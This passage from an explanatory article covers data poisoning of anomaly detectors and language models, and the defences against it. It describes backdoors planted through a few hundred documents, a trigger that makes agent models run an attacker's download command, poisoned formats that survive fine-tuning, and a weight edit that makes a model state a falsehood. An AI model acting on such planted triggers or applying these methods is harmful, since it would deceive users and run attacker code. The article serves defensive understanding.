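| Principal component analysis (PCA) | it breaks the usual relations between measurements | 0.813 | 0.045 |
| Histogram-based score (HBOS) | its separate measurements fall in rarely used ranges | 0.771 | 0.007 |
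| Cluster-based outlier factor (CBLOF) | it lies far from any large cluster | 0.754 | 0.182 |
| Isolation forest (IForest) | a few random cuts separate it from other records | 0.733 | 0.000 |
| Minimum covariance determinant (MCD) | it lies far from the centre of the most compact part of the data | 0.726 | 0.126 |

At their worst, LOF, KNN and ABOD scored between 0.20 and 0.22, no better than the rule that flags everything. Each also missed more than about 70% of attack records in at least one test.

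The steadier detectors are less accurate after clean training. PCA misses 31% of attack records and IForest misses 42%, compared with 20% for LSTM-AE. But when attack records were mixed into the training data, PCA's score never fell below about 0.77, while LSTM-AE's fell to 0.44. Whether PCA is the better choice depends on how far the plant's engineers trust their archive, and Ozbek and colleagues found that clean test results don't predict how a detector will behave if the archive contains attack records. PCA also trains in 1.5 seconds, compared with more than four minutes for KNN.

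### Why neighbour-based detectors break

Suppose a detector monitors only the level in a tank. Its training data contains 1,000 normal readings, all between 48 and 52, and an attack produces readings of 70. KNN scores a reading by its distance from the fifth-nearest training reading. For a reading of 70, that distance is about 18, far more than for any normal reading. If the training data also contains ten attack readings of 70, the fifth-nearest reading is another 70, so the score drops to 0, which is lower than the scores of most normal readings.

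A detector that measures the distance from the mean hardly notices the same ten readings:

new mean = (1,000 × 50 + 10 × 70) / 1,010 ≈ 50.2

The attack's score falls only from 20 to 19.8 because the mean is calculated from all 1,010 readings, so ten of them have little influence. KNN, by contrast, uses only five readings. HBOS and PCA also summarise all the training data at once. IForest builds each of its 100 trees from a random sample of 256 records, which would contain two or three attack records after a 1% injection.

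Attack records are close neighbours of each other because a plant's state changes slowly. The 54,621 attack records in the SWaT data come from 36 attacks, an average of about 1,500 records each, or about 25 minutes of nearly continuous readings. KNN, LOF and ABOD were trained on samples of 50,000 records. If the samples kept the 1% injection rate, each contained about 500 attack records, an average of 14 per attack, which is more than the five neighbours KNN needs.

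The same reasoning may explain why similarity-targeted injection did little harm to these three detectors at first but a great deal at 10%. Choosing the attack records closest to the average probably takes many from the same few attacks and leaves the others without neighbours. But a 10% injection into the full training pool uses about 27,700 of the 38,200 available attack records, so it covers most of the attacks no matter how the records are chosen.

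Feature noise had almost no effect on any detector, but it was very weak, typically 15% of each measurement's normal spread, and it pushed readings in random directions. Ozbek and colleagues warn that the result does not show how the detectors would perform against an attacker who pushes many readings the same way.

### How far the result reaches

All the figures come from one small plant, and some features of the experiment favour particular detectors. The random split put records from neighbouring seconds into both the training and test parts, so the planted records came from the same attacks that the detector later had to find. The results therefore apply to a plant that suffers an attack already in its archive. A new kind of attack would have fewer planted records close to it, and KNN might well still catch it.

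The team also tuned some detectors much more than others. They searched 426 configurations for the autoencoder and 216 for LSTM-AE, and chose the final versions partly by how well they withstood a 10% similarity-targeted injection. Most of the other detectors kept default or near-default settings. Choosing versions that withstood this injection may partly explain LSTM-AE's mild response to similarity-targeted injection at budgets up to 5%.

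Nobody in the study designed the planted records to defeat a particular detector, which matters most for the detectors that did well. PCA squares deviations, so a few extreme records can outweigh many ordinary ones, and an attacker who knows this can choose records to exploit it.

The team set a new threshold for every contaminated detector using clean, correctly labelled records, so a bad threshold does not explain KNN's collapse. If attack records score as low as normal ones, no threshold can separate them. In a real plant, the records used to set the threshold often come from the same archive as the training data, so the threshold might be wrong as well. But operators with clean, labelled records would see the detector's poor F1 score on them before putting it to use.

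### Moving a detector that keeps relearning

If operators retrain a detector on recent data, an attacker can gradually shift the range it accepts as normal, just as the false sensor reports moved the pressure alarm's monthly limit. Blaine Nelson and Anthony Joseph worked out in 2006 how much data this takes for a simple detector that keeps everything it has accepted. Kloft and Laskov's *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact* (2010) extended the analysis to detectors that discard older data.

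The detector stores n normal points and their mean, the centre. It accepts a new point if the point lies within a distance r of the centre, and then includes it when it next calculates the mean. The attacker knows the centre and wants the detector to accept a target point well outside this boundary. The attacker's best move is to send a point exactly on the boundary, in the direction of the target. The detector accepts it, the centre moves slightly towards the target, and the attacker repeats the step from the new position.

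If the detector keeps all its points, the first planted point is one of n + 1 and moves the centre by r/(n + 1). The second moves it by r/(n + 2), and so on. After m points:

shift = r × [1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + m)] ≈ r ln(1 + m/n)

Each point has less effect than the one before it, because it joins a larger crowd. Solving for m gives the number of points needed for a given shift:

m ≈ n × (e^(shift/r) − 1)

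With n = 1,000 and a target shift of 3r, this is 1,000 × (20.086 − 1), or about 19,086 points.

Suppose the detector holds only a fixed window of n points, and each new point replaces one at the centre. Because the number of points stays at n, every planted point moves the centre by the same amount, r/n. A shift of 3r therefore takes 3n planted points, or 3,000 when n is 1,000.

| Shift of the centre | Points needed if the detector keeps everything | Points needed with a fixed window of 1,000 |
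|---|---|---|
| 1r | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 2r | 6,389 | 2,000 |
| 3r | 19,086 | 3,000 |
| 5r | 147,413 | 5,000 |

At one record a second, an attacker who supplied every point could shift the centre of the fixed window by 3r in 50 minutes. The same shift would take more than five hours against a detector that kept every record, and the difference grows exponentially with the distance. But that detector is also slow to adapt to legitimate changes. If a new pump permanently alters the plant's normal state, the centre will take a very long time to move to the new state, and the detector will raise false alarms in the meantime.

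Kloft and Laskov show that if the detector discards a random point instead, each planted point still shifts the centre by r/n on average. They also simulated a detector that discards the stored point nearest to the new one, which keeps the stored set more varied. The centre still moved at a steady rate, and that rate increased with the number of measurements.

All these figures assume that the attacker supplies every new point. Suppose instead that the attacker supplies a share ν of them and that the rest are normal points whose average is the original centre. When the centre has moved a distance d, the planted points push it forward by νr/n per step on average, and the normal points pull it back by (1 − ν)d/n. The two effects balance at:

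d = r × ν/(1 − ν)

An attacker who controls 10% of the data can expect to move the centre by only 0.11r, however long the attack lasts. A shift of 3r would require controlling 75%. Kloft and Laskov checked the formula on requests to a real web server. For one known exploit, the formula predicted that the attacker would need 15.2% of the traffic. In a simulation, the attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%. Across 20 exploits, the required share was between about 5% and 15%, because most of them lay close to the boundary.

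A water tank may have only one level sensor, and an attacker who controls it supplies every reading of that level. The cap therefore gives little protection there, unlike on a busy website, where data from many honest visitors pulls the centre back.

### From network traffic to water tanks

In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) had already tried fast and slow poisoning on recorded traffic from Abilene, a research network with 12 main nodes. A PCA detector learned the usual pattern of traffic each week and looked for floods of data meant to overwhelm part of the network. During the week before a flood, the attacker added meaningless traffic to the target route, varying the amount so that the detector came to treat large swings there as normal. With clean training data, the detector missed 4% of floods. When the attacker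 increased traffic on the affected links by an average of 10%, the detector missed 24%. In a slower version, called Boiling Frog, traffic grew by about 5% a week, and after three weeks a flood had a 50% chance of escaping detection.

PCA's two results differ because the planted data differed. Ozbek and colleagues added records of attacks on a water plant, which nobody had chosen with PCA in mind, and PCA was one of the steadiest detectors in their study. The extra network traffic was designed to distort PCA's picture of normal variation. A low figure in the table is therefore evidence of how a detector handles careless contamination, but weak evidence of how it would handle a determined attacker.

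Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *ANTIDOTE*, defended against poisoning by replacing ordinary PCA with a version based on robust statistics, which limit the influence of extreme values. This version performed about as well as ordinary PCA on clean traffic and much better on poisoned traffic.

Kravchik and colleagues applied the slow attack to neural detectors in industrial plants. Their attacker controls one sensor and knows the detector completely. The detector retrains regularly on readings that did not trigger an alarm, so the attacker feeds it stretches of false readings that each come a little closer to the planned attack. The simpler of their two methods succeeded in 25 of the 28 combinations of seven SWaT attacks and four sequence lengths, and needed between 1 and 39 stretches of false readings.

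All three failures involved the attack with the slowly falling water level, on detectors with longer sequences and a threshold of 0.1. With the usual threshold of 0.2, one or two false stretches were enough for that attack at every sequence length. A lower threshold, much like a smaller r in the derivation, forces each false stretch to stay closer to what the detector already accepts.

These tests altered recorded data. A running plant is harder to poison because its controllers react to a false sensor reading, which changes other measurements, and the detector may flag those changes instead. In a simulated chemical plant, the poison could also trigger a safety shutdown too early. The attacker's knowledge of the detector matters too, since false signals designed for an autoencoder failed to hide the attack from a different type of neural network in all 70 configurations the team tried.

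### Defences and their costs

A hash of each day's readings would expose later edits to the historian's records, but not an attack that the sensors recorded accurately and nobody labelled. The other defences have to deal with authentic records that are unsuitable as examples of normal operation.

Where they work, robust statistics take the fewest resources of these options. Like the median, they assume that most of the data is sound. But even MCD, a robust method that calculates its centre from the most compact part of the data, lost up to 0.126 of its F1 score in the water study, more than ordinary PCA did, and it had the lowest score on clean data. Engineers therefore have to test a method on their own plant's records. As a more formal check for LOF, the one-class SVM and a clustering method, *Adversarial Anomaly Detection* suggests estimating in advance how few planted samples an attacker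 would need.

A protected calibration set is a batch of records that engineers have checked and stored separately, so that whoever contaminates the training data cannot reach it. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, use one to find planted pictures in the training data of image classifiers. They add random noise to each picture and measure how much the classifier's answer changes, which tends to be unusually little for planted pictures. They set the threshold for flagging a picture by measuring the same change on the calibration set, which limits the rate of false alarms. That limit holds only if the calibration set is clean and resembles the data under inspection. A water plant's calibration set resembles its new data for a while and then goes out of date, so somebody has to keep checking new records by hand.

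Operators can also restrict what a detector relearns from by capping the share of new data from any one source, lengthening the window or tightening the threshold. The first two make the detector slower to adapt to legitimate changes, and a tighter threshold usually brings more false alarms. On the SWaT data, however, Kravchik and colleagues found that the threshold could be lowered from 0.2 to 0.05 without a false alarm.

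False alarms can reveal an attack. As the centre moves towards the attacker's target, normal records on the opposite side begin to fall outside the boundary. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) shows that an operator can put a strict bound on the attacker's progress by stopping relearning when the false alarm rate passes a limit. The operator then has to work out whether an attack or an ageing pump caused the alarms.

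The most direct defence against slow drift is to keep an old copy of the detector that is never retrained. Vakhnovskyi (2026), in *Threat Modeling and Attack Surface Analysis of IoT-Enabled Controlled Environment Agriculture Systems*, recommends this for greenhouses, where detectors retrain as the crop grows and an attacker could hide a slow change behind the natural one. The operator would keep a "golden baseline" from the day the system went into service and compare later behaviour with it. The paper is a threat model and does not test the idea.

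In the centre calculation, such a copy could limit how far an attacker moves the centre. Suppose the detector may learn from a point only if the point also lies within 2r of the original centre. The mean of points inside that circle always stays inside it, so the centre can never move by 3r, whatever the attacker sends and for however long. But the rule also blocks a genuine change of 3r. Such changes do happen. Kravchik and colleagues cite a comparison of two datasets recorded at different times on the same testbed, in which a detector trained on the older data was useless on the newer. An old copy therefore works best as a prompt for a person to look at what has changed. After a genuine change, that person has to approve a new baseline and must be sure that the records behind it are clean.

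### Poisoned data with an unchanged anomaly score

All of these defences look for something unusual in the data. *Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design* (Tsuboi, Sasahara and colleagues, October 2026) shows that an attacker can sometimes change every record without making the data any more unusual. In the paper's scenario, engineers design a controller from recorded data because they don't know the machine's exact equations. The attacker falsifies the sensor readings only during recording. Before using the data, the engineers compute an anomaly score, which measures how far the readings depart from the best-fitting model among those the engineers consider possible.

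A tank gives a simple example. Let x be the distance of the water level above its target and u the amount by which a valve raises it in one step:

true behaviour: next x = x + u

A sensible controller sets u = −0.5x, which halves the error at each step. Now suppose the attacker reverses the sign of every recorded level, so that 3 above the target appears as 3 below. The false records fit a different rule perfectly:

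apparent behaviour: next x = x − u

The score is as good as before because a simple model still fits every record. But engineers who rely on this model will set u = +0.5x. On the real tank, the next error is then x + 0.5x = 1.5x, so the controller drives the level further from the target at every step.

Tsuboi and colleagues proved which transformations of this general type leave the score unchanged for any data, then searched among them for the most harmful. They tested the attack on a simulated vehicle suspension. With a controller designed from honest data, disturbances shrank to about 0.92 of their size at each step in the long run. With a controller designed from the poisoned data, they grew 2.67-fold, while the anomaly score stayed at practically zero. An earlier attack that altered the data by a similar amount made them grow 1.23-fold and raised the score to about 22,000.

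A median would not help here, because the attacker alters all the readings, not just a minority. But the attacker must know the machine's true equations and control all the state readings, and the test used only 15 time steps of noise-free data. The changes were also large. When the researchers limited the attacker to smaller changes, the controller became stable again, with disturbances shrinking to 0.99 of their size at each step.

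The proof also assumes that the engineers know nothing in advance about how the controls affect the machine. Anyone who knows that opening the tank's inlet valve raises the water level could reject the reversed records at once, even though their anomaly score is perfect.

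## A few hundred planted documents in a language model's training text

Nobody can check a language model's training text the way an engineer can check a tank's records against what its valves do, because the text runs to billions of words on every subject, most of them written by strangers. Training uses this text to set the model's weights, so anyone who can put text on the public web has some chance of influencing those weights.

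### From text to weights

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the start of a text, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a program takes a stretch of text, looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that really follows, and shifts the weights slightly to raise it. The error for each token is:

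loss = −ln(probability of the actual next token)

If the model gives the actual next token a probability of 1%, the loss is 4.6, and at 50% it is 0.69. The program repeats this procedure for billions of tokens, regardless of whether the text is true or who wrote it.

A pretrained model will continue almost any text, including a request for help with a crime. Developers therefore fine-tune it on a much smaller set of examples, such as answers to imitate or pairs of better and worse answers. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights set in pretraining and teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests.

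Outsiders have far more access to pretraining text than to fine-tuning examples. They can publish a page, edit Wikipedia, comment on somebody else's site or buy an expired web address. Fine-tuning examples often come from contractors, so an attacker would have to infiltrate that workforce.

### 250 documents and four sizes of model

An attacker who plants a backdoor wants the model to behave normally until the trigger appears. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested how many documents it takes to plant one in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). The team, from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, ran the largest experiment of its kind at the time.

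The planted documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets. Each document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 tokens picked at random. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 of these documents into the training text of models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They trained each combination of model size and document count three times, and also trained the two smallest models on half and double the usual amount of text, for a total of 72 models.

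To measure success, they had each model continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the perplexity of the results:

perplexity = e^(average loss per token)

A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The researchers counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the point at which the text gets visibly worse.

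The attack failed at every model size with 100 planted documents and succeeded at every size with 250, where the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. The charts Anthropic published with the study show a final rise of about 240 for the smallest model and roughly 400 to 500 for the other three. With 500 documents, the final rise was similar for all four.

### A count instead of a percentage

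Earlier experiments had given the attacker a fixed percentage of the training text, often 0.1%. Developers train larger models on more text, typically about 20 tokens per weight, so on that assumption an attacker needs more documents for a larger model. The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens:

share for the smallest model = 420,000 / 12 billion = 0.0035%

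share for the largest model = 420,000 / 260 billion ≈ 0.00016%

| Weights in the model | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed to reach 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

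Larger models also learn more from each example, which might have cancelled out the dilution. The runs with half and double the text help to separate the two effects because they keep the model's size the same. In the 600-million-weight model, the backdoor appeared after roughly the same number of planted documents whether the model trained on 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens.

A likely reason is that the trigger doesn't occur in ordinary text. In the pressure alarm, every honest reading pulls the mean back towards 50. Honest documents have no such effect on what follows a word they never contain. As a simplification, suppose that the model learns how often gibberish follows a given word:

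share followed by gibberish = planted uses / (planted uses + honest uses)

For the trigger, this is 250 / (250 + 0), or 100%, regardless of how much other text there is. For a common word with a million ordinary uses, it would be 0.025%. The formula does not explain why 100 documents failed. Attacks needed more planted examples when many of them fell into the same weight update, so Souly and colleagues suspect that an attack requires a minimum number of separate updates on planted text.

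The pattern also held for other behaviours. The team trained an existing model with 6.9 billion weights further, teaching it to switch from English to German when triggered by three Latin words. Poisoned examples made up between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples, but success depended on how many of them the model had seen. When the researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to do the same, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the full set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

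The number needed can differ from 250, however, depending on how the model is trained. In the GPT-3.5 Turbo tests, it rose from 20 to 90 poisoned examples when the researchers made each change to the weights 16 times smaller. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to generative AI, states without qualification that success depends on the absolute number of samples. That claim goes further than the evidence, which covers a few simple backdoors.

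Damage to a model's general quality, for instance, depends on the percentage of training text that is poisoned. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) compares poisoned and clean models on ordinary text with no trigger and finds that the relative increase in perplexity approximately follows a power law in the poisoned share.

### Whether a backdoor survives later training

A model that produces gibberish after a trigger word is less worrying than one that complies with harmful requests. The researchers chose gibberish partly because they could measure it without fine-tuning the model. They also planted a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests, but only in fine-tuning data. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the number of planted documents needed stays the same for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code.

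The main experiment also stopped before the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. In a small follow-up, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned models with the German backdoor to answer German questions in English. This cut the success rate to almost zero in the 6.9-billion-weight model, and to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo after about 100 examples. But they had chosen examples that opposed the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know that a backdoor exists, or what it does, cannot choose examples as well.

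Two 2026 studies tested whether the effects of poisoned pretraining data persist after fine-tuning on clean data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a more harmful behaviour, meant to make the model respond to a trigger by issuing a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's web address. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then fine-tuned them on clean data to carry out command-line tasks. One trigger was an odd row of punctuation marks. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear in a user's request without any action by the attacker.

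| Weights in the model | File-path trigger | Punctuation trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The figures are the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 attempts produced the malicious command after all the clean fine-tuning, so they are higher than the chance of getting the command in a single attempt. Without the trigger, the command appeared in at most 0.06% of attempts.

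The wording of the planted documents mattered a great deal. Documents that imitated a conversation, with the trigger in the user's message and the command in the reply, gave 3.2% for the file-path trigger in the largest model. The 92.7% came from ordinary-looking prose, such as a technical note stating that this kind of path calls for this command. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean fine-tuning replaces a learned pattern of replies more easily than it corrects a false claim the model has learned.

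These results do not test the fixed count, because every model trained on the same amount of text, and 0.1% of that text is about half a million documents. In one run the researchers planted only 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in the 2025 study. The punctuation trigger then worked on 1.4% of prompts. In this single run, a similar volume of poison left a trace of a harmful backdoor after fine-tuning, but a much weaker one than the gibberish result might suggest. Hu and colleagues also cite the 2025 study as evidence that poison survives fine-tuning, but that study left the question open.

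*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend with model size. The planted text had no trigger and favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. When it made up 0.1% of the training data, it raised the preference for the favoured company by about 19 percentage points in both the smallest pretrained model (65 million weights) and the largest (1.3 billion). After clean fine-tuning, 7.4 points of this remained in the smallest model but only 2.6 in the largest.

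Both findings may be right. Clean fine-tuning changes how a model answers ordinary questions, and a preference between companies shows up in those answers. A backdoor's trigger never appears during clean fine-tuning, so the training has less opportunity to correct the backdoor. The studies also differ in model size, poison format and type of fine-tuning, and neither tested a model as large as those that companies now sell.

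### Medical misinformation without a trigger

False medical claims can do harm without a trigger. In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, a team led by neurosurgeon Eric Oermann simulated an attack on the Pile, a widely used collection of training text. According to NYU Langone, Oermann's hospital system in New York, replacing as little as 0.001% of the training data with AI-written medical misinformation significantly raised the risk of harmful answers. The team also showed how an attacker could hide a fake article in a web page's code, where a crawler would collect it but a visitor would not see it. One example was an invented study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia.

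*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, reports a 4.8% increase in harmful completions. The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on standard tests, so a hospital that chose a model by those scores would not have known it was poisoned.

The dose of one part in 100,000 lies between the shares of training text that 250 documents made up for the smallest and largest models in the gibberish study. The two results are hard to compare, though, because medical misinformation competes with accurate text on the same subject and the gibberish had no such competing text. Testing a fixed dose in one dataset also doesn't show whether an attacker would need more misinformation for a larger dataset.

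Oermann's team proposed checking the model's answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a stored network of medical facts such as which drug treats which disease. In a simulation, the check caught 91.9% of the harmful content. The review gives an F1 score of 85.7%, which implies that about one in five of the check's flags was a false alarm.

This check runs while the model is in use, so it works regardless of how a false claim got into the weights. It also catches errors that no attacker planted. But the graph is itself a reference value, so somebody has to keep it accurate and protect it. A correct treatment too new to be in the graph might also be flagged as misinformation.

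### A dataset of web addresses

Some training datasets are lists of web addresses, without the pictures or pages themselves. A curator examines the content and publishes the list, and developers later download whatever each address then holds. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) that an attacker can buy expired domains on such a list and replace their content. They called this split-view poisoning because the curator and the developer see different content at the same address.

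In joint guidance on AI data security, the NSA, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and other agencies (2025) say that it often costs about $1,000 to control enough of a dataset to poison it. For COYO-700M, a collection of captioned images, it can cost as little as $60.

The curator chose the content correctly, but the attacker changed it on somebody else's server between listing and download, so this is an attack on storage. Training then uses the altered content to set the model's weights, so from then on the problem is in how the model's own reference values were set.

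To reveal changes made after an item was listed, the curator publishes a hash of each item with its address. The developer discards any download that doesn't match its hash. An item also fails the check if the change was harmless, such as a resized photograph, so the developer loses some good data.

A hash doesn't help if the page was already bad when the curator listed it, as with the pressure alarm's false limit. Wikipedia, for example, publishes snapshots of its pages twice a month at known times, so an attacker can make a false edit just before a snapshot, when editors have no time to undo it. The guidance cites an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. Its remedies are to save the pages in a random order, so that an attacker can't time the edit, or to freeze edits long enough for somebody to review them before publication.

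General crawls of the web, which supply most pretraining text, have no curator and so no original version to hash.

### From a comment box to the training set

An attacker doesn't need to own a page to put text on it. Graf and colleagues estimated how often a comment on somebody else's page would reach a training set. They searched 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and found comment sections on 3.4%. They then replaced comments in the saved copies with planted text, since posting on live sites could have harmed real users. Software that extracts text from web pages kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Three sets of filters, for basic quality rules, English and overall quality, then let through 28.8%, 40.4% and 47.1% of the pages that reached them, or about 5.5% in all:

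chance of inclusion = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

To get 250 documents into the final set, an attacker would have to check about 190,000 pages and post on the roughly 6,000 that have a comment section. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting, but they acknowledge that some sites may block bots in ways that a saved page does not reveal, and that they tested only one set of filters.

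Multiplying the two studies' results also overstates what they establish. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, so 250 of them contain fewer than 10,000 words, far less text than the 420,000 tokens in the gibberish experiment. Quality filters would also probably be more likely to remove a comment with hundreds of random tokens than a fluent question and answer about cars.

### What the joint guidance asks for at each stage

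The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners set out security measures for six stages of an AI system's life. The right-hand column below applies them to planted text.

| Stage | What the guidance asks for | Effect on planted documents |
|---|---|---|
| Plan and design | Plan data protection from the start and work out likely threats | Lets a developer decide early which sources to accept |
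| Collect and process data | Check integrity and authenticity, encrypt data, control access and transfer data securely | Exposes changes after listing, but not text that was bad from the start |
| Build and use the model | Protect data from tampering, check its quality and secure the training environment | Stops later tampering, but trains faithfully on any poison already accepted |
| Verify and validate | Test security, including with hostile inputs, and validate the data again | May reveal a backdoor if a tester happens on the trigger |
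| Deploy and use | Restrict access, secure connections and watch for anomalous behaviour | May reveal a backdoor once somebody uses it |
| Operate and monitor | Reassess risks, audit security and prepare for incidents | Helps contain the harm and trace its source |

For data from others, the guidance recommends a digital signature on arrival as well as the signed ledger. If the ledger fails its check before a training run, the developer should stop the run and audit the data. Buyers of finished models should ask the supplier to certify that none of the training data was known to be compromised. A supplier can honestly certify this even if the data contains poison that nobody has found. The agencies describe filtering at web scale as "a best-effort endeavor" and advise organisations that cannot vet web-crawled data not to use it.

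The guidance suggests adding clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned samples so that the model forgets them, provided there are few of them. This fits poorly with the gibberish experiment, published five months later, in which more than 20 times as much clean text did not weaken the backdoor. However, Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text after the poison slowly weakened the German backdoor.

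### Filters, records and limits on sources

If an attack's success depends on the number of planted documents, a filter has to catch nearly all of them when the attacker plants many. Suppose the filter must leave no more than 100, the number that failed in the gibberish experiment. It then has to catch 60% of 250 planted documents, 96% of 2,500, and 99.6% of 25,000.

Ordinary quality filters discard most planted comments, but they also discard most genuine ones. In the tests by Graf and colleagues, 5.5% of pages with planted comments got through, compared with 7.2% of pages with natural ones. Some developers have a language model rephrase web text before training on it, which works better than filtering against some attacks. In the same study, this rewriting removed gibberish-style poison but kept about two thirds of the false claims, because a faithful paraphrase preserves a false claim.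 The plain-prose documents that worked best for Hu and colleagues might survive rewriting for the same reason, but the rewriting test did not include them.

Provenance records would let a developer give less weight to pages with open comment forms, or treat text that appeared between two crawls as riskier. Graf and colleagues proposed both measures but did not test them. The records have to distinguish an article from the comments below it, because a record that names only the web page would list a respected newspaper as the source of a stranger's comment. Even if a developer later uses the records to find the planted documents, deleting those documents doesn't remove their effect from the model's weights, and the developer may have to retrain the model from scratch.

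Limiting how much text comes from any one source makes an attack take more work. If a developer accepts only one document per site, the attacker needs 250 sites, though an attacker who plants text in comments already reaches many sites. In Kloft and Laskov's analysis of anomaly detectors, an attacker with a small share of the data could move the centre only a short way. A small share doesn't limit a backdoor in the same way, because the backdoor needs only a fixed number of documents.

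The joint guidance goes further and suggests trusting a captioned image only if it appears on many websites. This could work for well-known pictures, but most text appears only once, and developers usually delete repeated text because duplicates distort training. An attacker can also repeat one false claim in thousands of wordings, as Hu and colleagues did, so that the claim seems widely accepted.

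### Looking for a trigger

A developer can also test the finished model for a backdoor, but ordinary tests are not enough. In the command-line study, the poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean one. Testing early does not help much either, because the backdoor barely showed after pretraining and emerged only once fine-tuning had taught the model the format of a conversation.

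Trying possible triggers one by one is impractical if the trigger is long enough, since a vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10^15 three-word sequences. Phrases that resembled the trigger also had little effect on the German backdoor, so a near miss gives a tester few clues. The file-path trigger would be easier to find, because it worked just as well with paths that had not appeared in the planted documents. A tester who thought of trying paths with company names would not need the exact one.

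The test also has to run many times. In the run with 2,500 documents, 1.4% of prompts produced the command at least once in 32 attempts, so the rate per attempt could have been as low as 0.04%.

Other methods look for suspicious inputs or for traces in the model itself. Souly and colleagues note in their review of such defences that a filter for improbable words in a user's input also flags innocent text, because real writing contains many unusual words. Some methods try to reconstruct a trigger from the model's internal activity. Others fine-tune the model on clean examples to erase the backdoor, but this can fail in large models.

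Hu and colleagues therefore consider it more practical to check the model's actions. When the model tries to run a command that downloads and starts a program, the surrounding software can block the command or ask a person to approve it, whatever the trigger was. This check would miss a false medical answer, which involves no command.

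## Model weights altered in a file or in a memory chip

A developer can train a model on sound data and still run a bad one if somebody changes the weights afterwards. Finished weights are a stored reference value, kept in a file on a company's disk or in a public repository. To run the model, a program usually copies them into the memory of a graphics processor (GPU), the chip that does most of a neural network's arithmetic. Altering the file affects everyone who loads it from then on, while altering the memory affects one running copy and leaves the file correct.

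### One false fact in a copied model

Developers share open models on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can open an account and upload files. In July 2023 the French company Mithril Security used the site for a demonstration called *PoisonGPT*. The company edited GPT-J-6B, a 6-billion-weight language model from the research group EleutherAI, to answer that Yuri Gagarin was the first person on the moon. It then uploaded the edited model under the account name EleuterAI, without the "h".

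Mithril used a published editing method, ROME, which changes a single matrix of weights inside the network. That matrix, W, turns a list of numbers k, which represents the subject of a sentence, into another list, Wk, from which later layers work out what to say. Suppose an editor wants k to produce the list v instead. In simplified form, the edit is:

new W = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Here kᵀ is the list k written as a row. When the input is k, the added term equals v − Wk, so the matrix now outputs v. When the input is at right angles to k, the added term is zero and the output stays the same. Lists for unrelated subjects tend to be nearly at right angles to k, so the edit barely affects other answers. On a standard test, the edited model's accuracy differed from the original's by about 0.1%.

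No user or scanner is known to have caught the edit. Mithril revealed it, and Hugging Face then disabled the copy. Comparing the file's hash with the hash of EleutherAI's original would have exposed the change immediately, but a hash published on the impostor's page would have matched the altered file.

### Altered numbers and packaged code

Some older file formats also allow a malicious model file to carry program code that runs when somebody loads it. The code can steal passwords or let an intruder into the computer while the model still gives correct answers. The Gagarin edit added no code and did harm by changing the weights so that the model gave a wrong answer.

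The two problems need different checks. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* describes Safetensors, a format from Hugging Face that stores weights and guarantees that loading them runs no hidden program. But a Safetensors file would have delivered the Gagarin edit unchanged. Running a model and watching what it does to the computer would also miss this edit, because a false answer about the moon landing causes no unusual activity on the machine. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis* used this method on 77,974 models from Hugging Face and flagged 23 as suspicious.

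Bad files also spread when developers reuse them. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) traced 16,977 models flagged as vulnerable, a much broader label than malicious, and found references to them in 5,040 code repositories. Developers had built 419 further models from 136 of the flagged models. If the owner of an original file repairs it, the models already built from it keep any flaws they inherited.

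### Who signs models

A model's publisher can sign a list of hashes of the release's files, as a state does for the data on a passport's chip. The user still has to know whose signature to expect, because Mithril could have signed its altered copy with its own key.

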